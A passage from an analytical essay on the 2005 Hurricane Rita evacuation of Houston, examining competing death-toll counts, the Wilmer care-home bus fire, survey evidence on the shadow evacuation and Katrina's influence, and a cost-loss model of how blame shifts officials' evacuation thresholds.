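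The temperature in Houston came close to 100°F, and many people turned off their air conditioning to save fuel or keep their engines from overheating. Investigators for the medical examiner of Harris County, which contains most of Houston, found temperatures of up to 112°F in vehicles where people had collapsed. Roadside centres had been useful on Wednesday, but the state had not stocked them for such a crowd, and ambulances could not get through the traffic. Families expecting a four-hour trip had no reason to pack water for a day. Robert Eckels, the Harris County judge, admitted afterwards that "we did not do a good enough job of telling people" that the drive might take 20 hours.

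### Counting the dead

The number of deaths attributed to the evacuation rose quickly in the first week. On 27 September Salon's *How Rita drove Texas crazy* (2005) gave a figure of 28, including 23 people who died in a single bus fire. On 29 September the Associated Press's *Number of Deaths Related to Rita Difficult to Determine* (2005) put the figure at about 60, out of roughly 100 deaths in Texas connected with the storm. A spokesman for Perry said officials in areas without power were "keeping notes on napkins". Also on 29 September, the Houston Chronicle published a figure of 107, now the best known.

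Later counts still differ, mostly because they cover different things. One of the higher counts comes from a 2008 review of large evacuations, done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to find lessons for the areas around nuclear power plants.

| Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Deaths listed under "excessive heat" in four Texas counties, without the bus fire | National Weather Service |
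| 73 | Deaths before Rita reached Texas, out of 139 that the state linked to the storm | The Texas Tribune |
| 90 | Deaths in the Texas evacuation, out of 111 linked to the storm | Zachria and Patel, listed by US Deadly Events |
| At least 106 | Deaths related to the evacuation, out of about 130 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| 107 | The Houston Chronicle's count of 29 September 2005 | US Deadly Events |
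| 118 | A preliminary count of all deaths connected with Rita, before officials had determined the causes | Eskovitz |

Eskovitz gives 118 as the total number of deaths for the storm, so the figure does not belong in a list of evacuation deaths. Eskovitz says that news reports linked at least 60 of the 118 deaths to the evacuation.

It is less clear what the 107 counts, and it probably includes some people who did not die because of the evacuation. Public Health Watch still gives it as the number of evacuation deaths, but the Chronicle's headline was "Exodus weighs heavily in death toll: 107", which reads more like a total for the storm in which the evacuation played a large part. US Deadly Events lists 107 both as evacuation deaths and as the storm's total. It also cites a 2006 article in a public health journal that counts 107 indirect deaths, which include anyone killed by the storm's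 consequences rather than by its wind or water. Some of those people died at home after the storm. Nine Texans died of carbon monoxide poisoning, most or all of them after the power failed. The CDC, the federal public health agency, traced nearly all such poisonings after Katrina and Rita to petrol generators.

The weather service's count of 49 deaths includes three people who, according to its notes on individual counties, died of carbon monoxide poisoning in a home without electricity. Without them, the count is 46. It excludes the bus fire, which happened near Dallas, outside the area the list covers. The service filed the deaths on its list under "excessive heat", which is not a medical finding for each person. The state attributed only ten deaths to hyperthermia, a dangerously high body temperature. Heat may well have contributed to many of the others, but a medical examiner cannot always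 tell a heart attack brought on by heat from one that would have happened anyway.

The state's count of 73 deaths is based on the date of death. It leaves out anyone who died on the way home, such as the man and two boys killed on Interstate 45 on 25 September when their car hit the median. It could also include people who never left, such as a man in Texas City who fell while apparently preparing for the storm.

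Zachria and Patel's figure of 90, from a 2006 medical conference abstract, is the best single estimate for Texas because it separates evacuation deaths from all others. Of the 90 people, 46 were found unresponsive in a vehicle, 23 died in the bus fire, 10 died while hospitals and care homes were moving their patients, and 11 died in other circumstances. In the case-by-case list in US Deadly Events, Texas deaths from the fire, road accidents and medical causes during the evacuation add up to a similar total of 87 to 92, although the list draws on some of the same local records.

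### How many would have died anyway

Roughly seven or eight of every 1,000 Americans died in 2005. At that rate, about 145 to 165 people in a group of 2.5 million would die in an ordinary three days, even without an evacuation. This is more than any of the counts of evacuation deaths.

The comparison shows that coincidence could account for a good many of the medical deaths, but not that the evacuation was harmless. The 145 to 165 would include many people in hospitals and hospices who were too ill to travel, so evacuees were probably healthier than average. The counts also leave out most deaths from ordinary causes, because officials included only deaths they connected with the storm. In Walker County, north of Houston, five people over 65 died in stalled traffic, all with existing medical problems and most with the air conditioning off. Amy Bradley, the local official who recorded the deaths,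 told the Associated Press, "Who's to say whether they would have died at home."

The death toll depends heavily on the rule for counting such cases. For Hurricane Harvey in 2017, Texas counted a natural death as indirectly related to the storm if physical or mental stress had worsened an existing condition and contributed to the death, according to the Texas Tribune's *State says Harvey's death toll has reached 88* (2017). Under that rule, a frail person who dies after 20 hours in a hot car will nearly always count, even if they had only days to live.

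A cautious minimum, leaving out every death that might have been a coincidence, is about 42. The bus fire killed 23 people, the state attributed ten deaths to hyperthermia, and US Deadly Events lists about nine deaths in Texas road accidents, though a few people would have died on the roads in any three days. Even this minimum is several times the seven deaths that Knabb and colleagues attribute directly to the storm.

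The ages of the dead suggest that the real number was well above the minimum. Without the three carbon monoxide cases, the weather service's list gives the ages of 44 people. Of these, 28 were 65 or older, as one would expect whether heat killed them or they happened to die of natural causes during the evacuation. But seven were 30 or younger, including a one-year-old boy and a 17-year-old girl, and people that young rarely die of natural causes. The evacuation therefore most likely caused between about 42 and 90 deaths, probably in the upper half of that range. Comparing all deaths in the evacuated counties that week with the same week in other years would narrow the range better than arguing over individual cases.

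Such a comparison might also raise the total. Every count in the table includes only deaths that someone connected with the storm, and people are less likely to make that connection when a person dies weeks after a journey. Researchers have found many of these later deaths among care-home residents.

### The Wilmer bus fire

At about 6 a.m. on Friday 23 September, a coach carrying 44 residents and staff from a care home in Bellaire caught fire on Interstate 45 near Wilmer, just south of Dallas. A passing motorist had noticed that the hub of the right rear wheel was glowing red and alerted the driver, who pulled over. Staff and passers-by had begun to get people off when smoke and flames filled the coach. The fire killed 23 people, aged between 68 and 100, and seriously injured two others. (Public Health Watch and some early reports give 24 deaths.)

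The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded that a wheel bearing had probably failed. The rear axle had too little lubricant, so the wheel overheated and set fire to the coach. The board also found that the operator, Global Limo, had not maintained the coach properly and that doing so might have prevented the fire.

A coach in that condition could have caught fire on any long trip, so traffic and official orders do not explain why the bearing failed. The evacuation does explain why dozens of very old people were aboard, few of whom could have got off quickly without help. Bellaire, in the southwest of the Houston area, is too far inland for the surge to reach. The deaths belong in the toll of the evacuation, but they are weak evidence about the effects of gridlock, because better roads would have shortened the journey without making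 the coach safe.

More than ten care homes had arranged to use the same bus company, which had too few vehicles when they all called at once. Each home's plan could have looked adequate by itself, and only someone who compared the contracts would have seen that the plans could not all work on the same day.

### The risk of moving care-home residents

The fire was the worst of several disasters involving care homes. A Houston Chronicle investigation found 18 other care-home residents whose deaths were linked to the evacuation. With the 23 who died on the coach, that makes 41, almost half of the 90 deaths if the two counts use similar definitions. McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, reported that care-home residents made up at least two-thirds of the documented deaths in one coastal county, even excluding the fire.

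State rules required homes to have evacuation plans, but many had never tested theirs and some had none. The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations* describes how, late in the evacuation, school and charter buses carried residents who used oxygen tanks. Five of the homes hired school buses that had no air conditioning. Some residents spent up to 24 hours on the road.

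Moving frail people is dangerous even when the roads are clear. They can become dehydrated or cold, and doctors at their destination may not know what medicines they take. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi* (Igarashi, Tagami and colleagues, 2018) summarises the main research. Dosa and colleagues studied long-stay residents of American care homes exposed to four hurricanes, including Katrina. There were 579 more deaths in the 90 days after the storms than in the same months of the two previous years. Because that total includes residents who stayed put, Dosa and colleagues also estimated how much evacuation itself raised the chance of dying within 90 days.

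Igarashi and colleagues report an increase "from 2.7% to 5.3%". These figures are probably the low and high estimates of the increase itself, but they could mean that the risk rose from the first to the second, an increase of 2.6 percentage points. On either reading, evacuating 1,000 residents leads to at least 26 extra deaths within three months, and perhaps as many as 53. A count that reporters compiled in the first week after Rita would include hardly any of those deaths.

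Research on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident supports the same conclusion. Nomura and colleagues followed 328 residents of five care homes near the plant and found that their risk of death after the evacuation was about 2.7 times what it had been before the earthquake. The risk was also about twice as high after a resident's first move as after later ones, which suggests that haste and poor preparation caused much of the harm. But an earthquake and tsunami had just struck the region, and food and medicine were scarce, so the evacuation may not have caused the whole increase.

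The patients Igarashi and colleagues studied came from hospitals rather than care homes. A hospital 100 kilometres from the plant took in 97 of them. Some travelled by ambulance and others by bus with a doctor on board, and none died or got worse on the way. Of the 86 the researchers could trace, 41 were dead nine months later. Without a similar group who stayed behind, nobody can say how many of those deaths the move caused. But the result does show that an evacuation can't be called safe just because nobody died on the journey.

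These estimates change the threshold for evacuating a care home. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hurricane hits. If moving the residents adds 2.6 percentage points to their risk of death, evacuating saves lives on average only if staying through a hit would kill more than 26% of them. If moving them adds 5.3 points, staying through a hit would have to kill more than 53%. Staying could be that deadly in a building that the sea will flood, as it was in the home near New Orleans whose owners faced charges after Katrina, but it almost certainly would not be in a sound building on high ground with a generator and staff. A manager in Bellaire who had seen those charges on the news had a strong personal reason to hire a bus, but the medical evidence mostly favoured staying.

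Good preparation can lower the risk of moving patients. The University of Texas Medical Branch, a large hospital in Galveston, had never evacuated all its patients in its 114-year history, but it did so in 12 hours using ambulances, buses, helicopters and planes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review attributes the speed to earlier planning discussions.

### Other hurricane evacuations

People rarely die in large evacuations in the United States. According to earlier studies cited in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, evacuations of more than 1,000 people happen about three times a month somewhere in the country, generally without harm. Evacuations for other hurricanes around that time also involved more than a million people each.

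| Hurricane | People who left | Deaths attributed to the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Georges, 1998 | 1.2 million | 0 |
| Floyd, 1999 | 2.6 million | 0 |
| Ivan, 2004 | 2.3 million | 4 |
| Katrina, 2005 | 2 million | 1 |
| Rita, 2005 | 2.5 to 3.7 million | 90 to 107 |

Rita combined very long delays with heat close to 100°F, a fuel shortage and large numbers of care-home residents on buses. The size of the evacuation cannot explain the difference, since Floyd's was about as large as the lower estimates for Rita's. Long delays alone cannot explain it either. Some of Ivan's evacuees were stuck in jams for as long as 36 hours, and roadworks during Georges narrowed the interstate west of New Orleans to a single lane.

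Some of the difference, however, must come from how deaths were counted. At ordinary death rates, more than 100 of the two million people who fled Katrina would have died within three days, yet officials attributed only one death to that evacuation. Louisiana's coroners soon had well over a thousand other bodies to deal with and little reason to ask whether a long drive had killed an old man. After Rita, Houston was largely undamaged, its medical examiner was at work, and reporters were already writing about the traffic. If officials had examined the earlier evacuations as closely, they would probably have found deaths in those the table lists with zero. The totals would still be unlikely to reach 90, and officials would have recorded a coach fire that killed 23 people in any evacuation.

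Katrina's evacuation also shows that a region can learn from a bad traffic jam. Louisiana first used contraflow during Ivan, with only modest success. By the following August its planners had improved the scheme, worked out with Mississippi how to run it, and handed out leaflets telling residents when their area would leave. They opened the reversed lanes early for Katrina, and people with cars got out of New Orleans faster than experts had thought possible. Less than four weeks later, Texas officials had to improvise their own contraflow, though they had a working example in the next state.

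### What the evacuation achieved

Most of the traffic had left the surge zones about a day before Rita came ashore. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review calls the evacuation of Galveston "very successful". Tricia Wachtendorf, of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, told The Christian Science Monitor that moving so many people was a success despite the delays.

The same federal review calls the Rita evacuation as a whole "by most accounts a failure". This is compatible with its praise for Galveston, which concerns whether an island in danger emptied in time rather than what happened to everyone on the roads. The praise still needs some caution, because the review's summary offers little to measure success by apart from the hospital, and islanders who escaped the surge zone then spent up to 35 hours reaching their destinations.

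Many drivers feared that the hurricane would catch them in their cars, but this was less likely than they thought. The weather service judged that people had ample time to get away before conditions worsened, and the main routes around Houston had almost cleared by Friday afternoon. The deaths resulted mainly from the length of the journey, and most people did not need to make a long one. Baker (2017), in *Reflection on Lessons Learned*, attributes over 100 of at least 119 storm deaths to the evacuation. Even if the true share was lower, shorter trips would have prevented many of these deaths.

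Evacuees travelled about 200 miles on average. A family from Galveston could have escaped the surge by driving 50 miles to a solid house on high ground in Houston, if they knew someone there who had not also left. Maya Hart's family drove for a day, slept by the roadside and stopped near Lumberton when her truck could go no farther. Lumberton is just north of Beaumont, in the part of Texas that Rita hit hardest.

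## Who left, and how far Katrina explains it

Officials' evacuation orders for the surge zone were sound given the forecasts they had. But roughly half of the people who left lived in places that no official had asked to evacuate, so explaining the excess evacuation mostly means explaining why those households decided to leave.

Before the storm came ashore, Texas officials were already using the phrase "the Katrina effect" for the extra departures they attributed to fear left by Katrina. The phrase appears in a New York Times article by Ralph Blumenthal and David Barstow, which Schipper (2005), in *Re*, reposted on a transport mailing list. Frank Gutierrez, who coordinated emergency management for Harris County, told the newspaper that more people had left than should have, because the damage in Louisiana had scared them. Mike Cox, a spokesman for the state transport department, said nobody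 could have predicted so much fear: "Not one of our 15,000 employees is a psychologist." Both may have been right, but they worked for governments whose plans had just failed, and it was more comfortable to blame a one-off fright than a poor plan. Officials had also added to that fear, as when White told people on Wednesday, "Don't follow the example of New Orleans."

### What the surveys found

Bob Stein of Rice University and Richard Murray of the University of Houston polled residents of Harris County and seven adjacent counties for the Houston Chronicle and the television station KHOU. Mack (2005) reported the results in *Most Say They'd Evacuate Again* on 6 October, 12 days after landfall. About half of the residents had left, 62% in areas where officials had ordered or recommended evacuation and 42% elsewhere. About 70% of those who left said they feared the storm's wind and flooding,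 and only one in five gave an evacuation order as the main reason.

Stein, Dueñas-Osorio and Subramanian (2010), in *Who Evacuates When Hurricanes Approach*, later analysed a 2005 survey of 651 people in the eight-county Houston area. They found that higher shares had left, 76% inside the evacuation zones and 47% outside.

Texas A&M University's Hazard Reduction and Recovery Center began a mail survey three months after the storm and got usable replies from about 1,000 households in seven Texas counties. The researchers used each household's address to place it on the official evacuation map. In Galveston and Harris counties, 92% of the households in the evacuation zones had left, as had 36% of those farther inland.

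Zhang, Morss and colleagues (2007) asked most directly about Katrina in *An In-Person Survey Investigating Public Perceptions of and Responses to Hurricane Rita*. In March and April 2006, their students interviewed 120 people on beaches and fishing piers and in shops, hotels and homes. Only 24 lived in the Houston area. The rest came from around Galveston, Beaumont and Port Arthur, where nearly everybody had been ordered to evacuate, so the interviews provide little evidence about people inland.

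| Survey | Who answered | When | Left from evacuation areas | Left from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronicle/KHOU poll, reported by Mack | Residents of eight Houston-area counties | By 6 October 2005 | 62% | 42% |
| Stein and colleagues | 651 residents of eight Houston-area counties | 2005 | 76% | 47% |
| Texas A&M mail survey | 267 households in Galveston and Harris counties | From late December 2005 | 92% | 36% |
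| Zhang and colleagues | 120 residents, mostly on the coast | March and April 2006 | Over 90% of the whole sample | – |

Stein worked on both the poll and the 2010 paper, which probably draw on the same interviews, so the gap between 62% and 76% is unlikely to be due to chance. More likely, the researchers defined the evacuation area differently. The poll included every place where officials had ordered or recommended leaving. If the paper used a narrower area, it would have counted people who received only a recommendation as outside it.

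A change like that can raise both percentages. Take 1,000 residents, of whom 500 left. For 62% and 42% to fit that total, 400 people must live inside the evacuation areas, where 248 leave, and 600 outside, where 252 leave. For 76% and 47% to fit it, only about 100 can live inside. The other 300 now count as outsiders, and about 57% of them left. That is a believable rate for people who had received a recommendation but no order. Taking them out of the inside group raises its average, and adding them to the outside group raises that one too. (The paper also looks at whether people knew their zone. If it sorted them by where they thought they lived, that would have a similar effect, since people who believe they are in a zone are more likely to leave it.)

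The 92% in the mail survey fits this explanation, because the official map zones are the narrowest of the three definitions. The 36% inland is lower than either of Stein's figures, but it comes from just 98 households, so its margin of error is nearly ten percentage points.

### The size of the shadow evacuation

In the poll's version of the example, 252 of the 500 people who left came from outside the evacuation areas. Applying that share to 2.5 million evacuees gives a shadow evacuation of about 1.25 million people. The result is sensitive to rounding. If 48% of residents left instead of 50%, the outside share rises to 61%, and if 52% left, it falls to 40%. A fair range is 1 to 1.5 million people. Blumenthal and Barstow's article put the number who fled relatively safe areas at "tens of thousands", which was far too low.

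The best-known estimate is higher. Baker puts the shadow evacuation at two-thirds of all evacuees, and other accounts repeat the figure as the share who were not required to leave. Nobody recorded where each car came from, so a figure like this has to come from a survey or from subtracting one total from another. The 2010 paper's percentages give two-thirds if a little under a quarter of the population lived in the evacuation zones. Subtracting the 1.25 million evacuees that planners expected from the 3.7 million that Eskovitz reports also leaves about two-thirds (66%). But that calculation would be a mistake, because the 3.7 million covers the Texas coast as well as Houston, while the 1.25 million was a plan for the Houston area alone. Using the Houston figure of 2.5 million instead leaves half.

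The estimate that two-thirds of evacuees were not required to leave is plausible, and may even be low, if "required" means under a mandatory order. But that count includes people under a voluntary recommendation, who were not shadow evacuees because officials had asked them to go. Half is a better estimate of the share who left without being asked.

Even that boundary is blurred, because on a generous reading of White's announcement much of Houston had been asked to go.

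### When people left, and in how many cars

About a third of the evacuees in the poll left on Wednesday 21 September, when the orders came. More than half left on Thursday, after what Mack calls the most ominous forecast of the week. If those shares hold for all 2.5 million evacuees, over 800,000 people left on Wednesday, two-thirds of the highest total planners had expected for the whole evacuation.

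Huang (2025) found that inland traffic got in the way of coastal residents before their planned 12-hour head start was over. Most evacuees left between 60 and 24 hours before landfall, or between Wednesday afternoon and the early hours of Friday. Poorer coastal households tended to leave later, so they were more likely to meet the inland traffic. The shadow evacuation therefore slowed some of the people with the best reason to leave and the least money for a long trip, as well as the shadow evacuees themselves.

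Households also took more cars than they needed. Nearly half of the evacuees in the poll travelled in more than one vehicle, including 30% of those who left with three companions or fewer and could have fitted into one car. Households that drove took about 1.5 vehicles on average. If evacuees had filled their cars as planners assumed, about 1.3 million vehicles would have set out instead of 1.7 million. Stein thought people were saving their cars, their most valuable possession after the house, which is sensible before any flood. This habit explains part of the traffic even if fear played no role. Katrina may have made people more anxious about losing a car, but none of these surveys tested that.

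### Katrina against the other causes

More people cited Katrina when interviewers asked about it directly. Zhang and colleagues first asked an open question about what had mattered most in the decision. Of the 109 evacuees who answered, 33 mentioned the storm or its forecast, 31 their own or their family's safety, 17 an evacuation order that had been issued or was imminent, and 11 Katrina. The interviewers also asked everyone whether Katrina and the events in New Orleans had influenced the decision, and 55% said yes. About half of that group mentioned the flooding, death and misery they had seen, and about a quarter worried that what happened in New Orleans after the storm would happen to them.

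Ten per cent is probably too low an estimate of the people who left because of Katrina, since people asked for their main reason rarely give every cause. Fifty-five per cent is too high, because it includes people who stayed, and some of those influenced by Katrina may have left anyway. By the time of the interviews, newspapers had been writing about "the Katrina effect" for six months, which gave people a ready-made explanation to agree with.

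Ten percent of 2.5 million is 250,000 people, a fifth of the number by which departures from the Houston area exceeded the planners' maximum. This figure only illustrates the scale, because too few of the people interviewed lived in Houston to support an estimate.

A deeper problem is that people's fear of Rita was mixed with fear left by Katrina. Under the governor's rule, Katrina could have raised a household's estimate of L, the loss from staying through a hit. A woman who left for that reason would truthfully tell a pollster that she was afraid of the storm, so the 70% who gave that answer could include many people whom Katrina had frightened, or very few. No survey can separate the effects of the two storms in a reason like the one Maria Torres gave Mack. Torres, whose three-hour drive took 21 hours, said that people had already seen what happened in Louisiana and that the news had suggested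 Rita would be worse.

Comparing places avoids some of this difficulty. In the Texas A&M survey, 36% of inland households left in the Houston area and 78% around Beaumont, where the forecast pointed from Thursday on. The rates should have been similar if memory of Katrina was the main reason people left, since residents of both regions had watched the same pictures from New Orleans, and Houston had taken in far more of the people who fled it. The storm people expected and the accompanying evacuation orders seem to have mattered a great deal, though Katrina may still have raised both figures.

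Rita's forecast also gave people inland reason to fear the wind, which reaches farther than storm surge. Officials drew their zones by surge, but Stein and colleagues found that perceived risk from wind helped to explain who left. In *How Risk Perceptions Influence Evacuations From Hurricanes*, Stein, Dueñas-Osorio and colleagues concluded that people respond more to how serious the danger seems overall than to the type of hazard. A warning about a Category 5 storm surge can therefore lead a family to leave even if the surge could never reach them. In the poll, people who left from outside the evacuation areas were slightly more afraid than those who left from inside them. Stein's explanation was that people who choose to live in a place like Galveston have already accepted the risk.

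The effect of alarming broadcasts is harder to assess. Television was the main source of forecasts for most of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed, and 76% checked the forecast at least once an hour in the last day or two. The 2010 paper lists the media among the influences on who left. But across 13 studies of real hurricanes, the correlation between relying on the news and evacuating averages only 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Broadcasts may still have influenced people's decisions, because when nearly everyone is watching, there are few non-viewers to compare them with. The coverage of Rita also kept returning to New Orleans.

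Unclear evacuation zones led some people to leave. Margaret Nerbonne told Mack that she left because she kept hearing that people in her ZIP code should go and feared big trees would fall on her house. She drove about 40 miles to friends in Cypress and avoided most of the hardship. The evacuation plan used colour-coded maps. Afterwards, an engineer on the governor's task force proposed organising and announcing evacuations by ZIP code, according to the Texas Transportation Institute's *Houston versus the hurricane*. Most evacuees had already left by Friday, when officials stressed that people on high ground should stay at home.

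Neighbours probably mattered more than most people realised. Across eight studies of real hurricanes, seeing other people leave has an average correlation of 0.32 with evacuating, almost as high as the 0.36 for receiving an official warning. This influence would also have multiplied any effect that Katrina had. If Katrina alone persuaded 300,000 people to go, and every ten departures prompted four more, those 300,000 would prompt another 120,000, who would prompt 48,000, and so on, for a total of 500,000. The additional 200,000 would have left because they saw others leaving, and might never mention Katrina to an interviewer.

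People's stated reasons for leaving may understate the effect of official warnings. Few people named an order as their main reason, but people who receive a warning are much more likely to leave than those who don't. The low number who credited orders was also not unique to Rita. In surveys published in 1998 and 2000, Dow and Cutter found that about 20% of coastal residents in the Carolinas relied on official warnings when deciding. That matches the one in five in Houston, though the questions differed. The poll is therefore not evidence that Katrina made Texans stop listening to officials and follow their fears.

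Hurricane Floyd, in 1999, is the closest comparison for how many people might have fled Rita without Katrina. Its evacuation was as large as the lower estimates for Rita's, though no American city had flooded in the weeks before, so a large and powerful hurricane can evidently prompt millions of people to leave by itself. But Floyd threatened the coasts of several states, so a larger share of its evacuees may have come from places under orders, and the total doesn't show how many left from inland. When Cutter and colleagues (2011) asked South Carolina residents what they would do in a major hurricane, 69% of those inland said they would leave, compared with 75 to 85% in the risk areas. People tend to overstate their readiness to leave, but the 42% who left from outside Houston's evacuation areas still doesn't seem so high that only a recent catastrophe could explain it.

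Katrina was probably a cause of the shadow evacuation, but not the main one. A reasonable guess is that it added some hundreds of thousands of people, directly or through their neighbours, to an evacuation that would have exceeded the plan anyway. A firmer estimate would require a similar threat to Houston shortly before Katrina for comparison, and there was none. Stein believed that Katrina had affected people's behaviour, but doubted that it would have had the same effect if it had struck six months earlier. The poll did not measure this effect of memory, so his view is an expert judgment.

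### What residents thought afterwards

Nearly 70% of poll respondents rated the local government's response as excellent or good. Stein had expected people who spent more than ten hours on the road to say they would never evacuate again, but found they had no regrets. If another Category 4 hurricane threatened Houston, 62% said they would leave.

The approval is less surprising given how many residents avoided the worst of the evacuation. About half had stayed at home, and just over half of those who left finished their trips in under ten hours. Only 21% of evacuees, or about a tenth of all residents, spent 20 hours or more on the road. The question also covered the response in general, so people may have been giving credit for the effort or for the contrast with New Orleans, and the families of those who died would be a tiny part of any sample. Still, in the first two weeks, most residents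 did not hold the false alarm or the worst traffic jam in the city's history against the people who ran the local response.

Most of the evacuees Zhang and colleagues interviewed six months later did not regret leaving either. Of the 111 interviewed, 62 said they would do something differently next time, including 32 who would leave earlier. If all inland households left earlier, they would be on the road before coastal residents had started to leave.

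## Explanations offered since 2005: blame, fresh memory and learning

Writers since 2005 have offered three reasons why people respond more strongly to a danger after a missed warning. The first is that the last disaster is fresh in memory, so people overrate the risk of a repeat and overlook other dangers. The second is that people in charge have seen someone blamed for waiting, so they act sooner to protect themselves. The third is that the disaster revealed facts that make acting sooner the right choice. Unlike the households that left inland Houston, which had to answer to nobody for their choice, officials had to face voters and had just watched a criminal case begin in Louisiana, so fear of the storm may not fully explain what they did.

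All three can affect the same official in the same hour, but they predict different patterns.

| | Fresh memory | Blame | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes | Anyone who followed the disaster, including households | People whom others could hold responsible | Anyone who did not already know the facts |
| Which decisions change | Those that resemble the last disaster | Those where a miss would be visible and severe | Those to which the new facts apply |
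| How long the change lasts | Until the memory fades | As long as officials expect punishment for a miss | Until better information arrives |
| Attention to the dangers of the response | Falls | Falls, unless critics blame officials for those too | Stays the same or rises |

### Fresh memory

Dorf calls the error the "salience fallacy". People guard against risks that are vivid or recent and neglect the rest, so their total risk can rise. His historical example is the Maginot Line, which France built along its border with Germany after the trench warfare of the First World War. In 1940 the German army went around it, through the Low Countries and the Ardennes forest, which French planners had thought impassable. Dorf also cites the Americans who drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although driving was roughly ten times as dangerous per mile.

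In terms of the C/L rule, Dorf accused Houston's officials of leaving something out of C, the cost of evacuating, rather than of overrating L, the loss from staying through a hit. Governor Perry's appeal to the coast on 21 September, quoted in The Texas Tribune, fits that charge. He said, "Homes and businesses can be rebuilt; lives cannot," mentioning lives only as something people could lose by staying.

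Dorf's examples are persuasive partly because he chose them after things had gone wrong. Few people write columns about a government that prepared for a repeat of the last disaster and then faced one. Dorf also concedes that travellers in late 2001 may have reasonably believed the odds had changed, since nobody had hijacked and crashed four airliners in one day before September 11. If so, they were learning from the attacks, and the example doesn't distinguish the effect of learning from that of fresh memory.

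The argument has a bigger problem in Houston, because Texas planners were neglecting the dangers of an evacuation before Katrina formed. Their exercises in June 2005 did not test how much traffic the roads could carry, although Hurricanes Floyd and Ivan had both caused enormous jams. The pictures of New Orleans came later, so at most they kept officials from noticing this omission in the three weeks between the storms.

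Behavioural economists usually recommend leaving such decisions to experts. Dorf doubted that this would be enough, because the French generals were experts too, and Houston's mayor had emergency managers to consult. He preferred wide public consultation because somebody will usually think of the risk that isn't in the news. American agencies already publish most proposed regulations and invite comments before adopting them. Three doctors used this process to warn that compulsory child seats on aircraft could lead families to drive instead.

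Consultation is too slow to use once a hurricane is approaching. Barely a day separated the state's evacuation timetable from White's order, so consultation could have improved only a plan that was already written. If Texas had asked for comments in 2004, a fuel distributor might have pointed out that tankers would get stuck in the evacuation traffic. But few people comment on plans for a disaster they don't expect, and governments that have just had one tend to hurry. *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), by the political scientist Birkland, describes how federal officials replaced the national disaster plan after Katrina. They had far longer than a day, but still tried to write the new plan with almost no input from state and local emergency managers.

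### What Katrina could teach Houston

A disaster can attract enormous attention without adding much information, as Birkland argues happened with 11 September. The attacks changed how the public saw terrorism, but specialists had considered the risk for years and learned little more about its size. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had also coped reasonably well. Congress nevertheless created the Department of Homeland Security and moved FEMA into it. Birkland argues that the new emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, though FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks. Some critics think the older FEMA would have handled Katrina better, but Birkland allows that the storm might have overwhelmed it too.

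Texas officials learned from Katrina how slow rescue could be and how many people would need help to leave. They also learned that a hurricane could weaken to a Category 3 before landfall, as Katrina had, and still drive a surge of more than 25 feet into Mississippi, so a forecast that Rita would weaken was less reassuring than it would have been before Katrina. The failure of the New Orleans floodwalls was much less relevant to Houston, most of which lies well above sea level and doesn't depend on walls to stay dry.

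These facts justify only a modest change in the threshold. If C is 10, and slow rescue raises L from 200 to 250, the threshold for evacuating falls from 5% to 4%. L would have to double to halve the threshold. For a house on high ground, where neither the surge nor the rescue boats matter much, the threshold should hardly move. Learning can therefore explain a somewhat earlier evacuation order at the coast, but not a much wider one.

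Officials can also learn how to evacuate people more safely, which lowers C. The best example from Rita is the University of Texas Medical Branch, the Galveston hospital that emptied in 12 hours. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the hospital discharged or moved 427 patients. Staff had learned from Katrina to track where each patient went and to send as much information as possible with them. They used checklists on the wards and at two evacuation stations, prepared medicines for every patient and copied the most important parts of the records. They moved the critically ill while they still had the most control over conditions. People who were only frightened by what happened in New Orleans, or worried about their jobs, would have had less reason to work out these details.

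### Adding blame to the threshold

The C/L rule describes what is best for the public, but an official who expects blame also has two personal losses to consider. Let Bm be what the official expects to lose from blame for a miss, when people stay and the storm hits. Let Bf be what the official expects to lose from blame for a false alarm. Both use the same units as C and L.

| | Storm misses | Storm hits |
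|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | C + Bf | C |
| Stay | 0 | L + Bm |

With a probability p of a hit, staying costs the official p(L + Bm) on average. Evacuating costs C + (1 − p)Bf, because the false alarm happens only if the storm misses. Evacuating is cheaper for the official when p(L + Bm) is greater than C + (1 − p)Bf. Moving the terms with p to one side gives the official's threshold:

p = (C + Bf) / (L + Bm + Bf)

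If an official expects no blame for either mistake, the threshold is again C/L. With C = 10 and L = 200, the best threshold for the public is 5%. An official who expects blame of 50 for either mistake has a threshold of 60/300, or 20%. Equal blame makes this official far too slow to act, because at low probabilities nearly every evacuation is a false alarm.

Suppose a neighbouring city then floods, its mayor is disgraced, and Bm rises sevenfold to 350. The official's threshold falls to 60/600, or 10%. The official now evacuates much more readily and seems to be overreacting to the neighbour's disaster, but still acts later than the public interest requires. The lower threshold is therefore a correction, even though the motive is selfish. It would drop below 5% only if Bm exceeded 950.

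The figure of 950 is 19 times Bf because, when the chance of a hit is 5%, an evacuation is 19 times as likely to be a false alarm as to avert a disaster. Blame for a miss has to be 19 times as heavy as blame for a false alarm to offset those odds. In general, Bm has to exceed Bf by a factor of (L − C)/C before blame makes an official act too soon. That factor shrinks quickly if evacuation is dangerous or there is little to lose by staying.

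| Situation, with Bf = 50 | C | L | Best threshold for the public | Official's threshold, Bm = 50 | Official's threshold, Bm = 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, safe evacuation | 10 | 200 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Coast, dangerous evacuation | 40 | 200 | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Inland, safe evacuation | 10 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 14% |

The same increase in blame improves the decision about a coast that people can leave safely, but it makes officials slightly too willing to order an evacuation if the roads are dangerous, and far too willing inland. This roughly matches the orders before Rita, which were defensible for the surge zones and much more doubtful inland. But the inland result assumes that people would blame an official as harshly for damaged roofs as for drowned families. If Bm inland were only 35, the official's threshold would be 57%, and blame would make an unnecessary evacuation slightly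 less likely.

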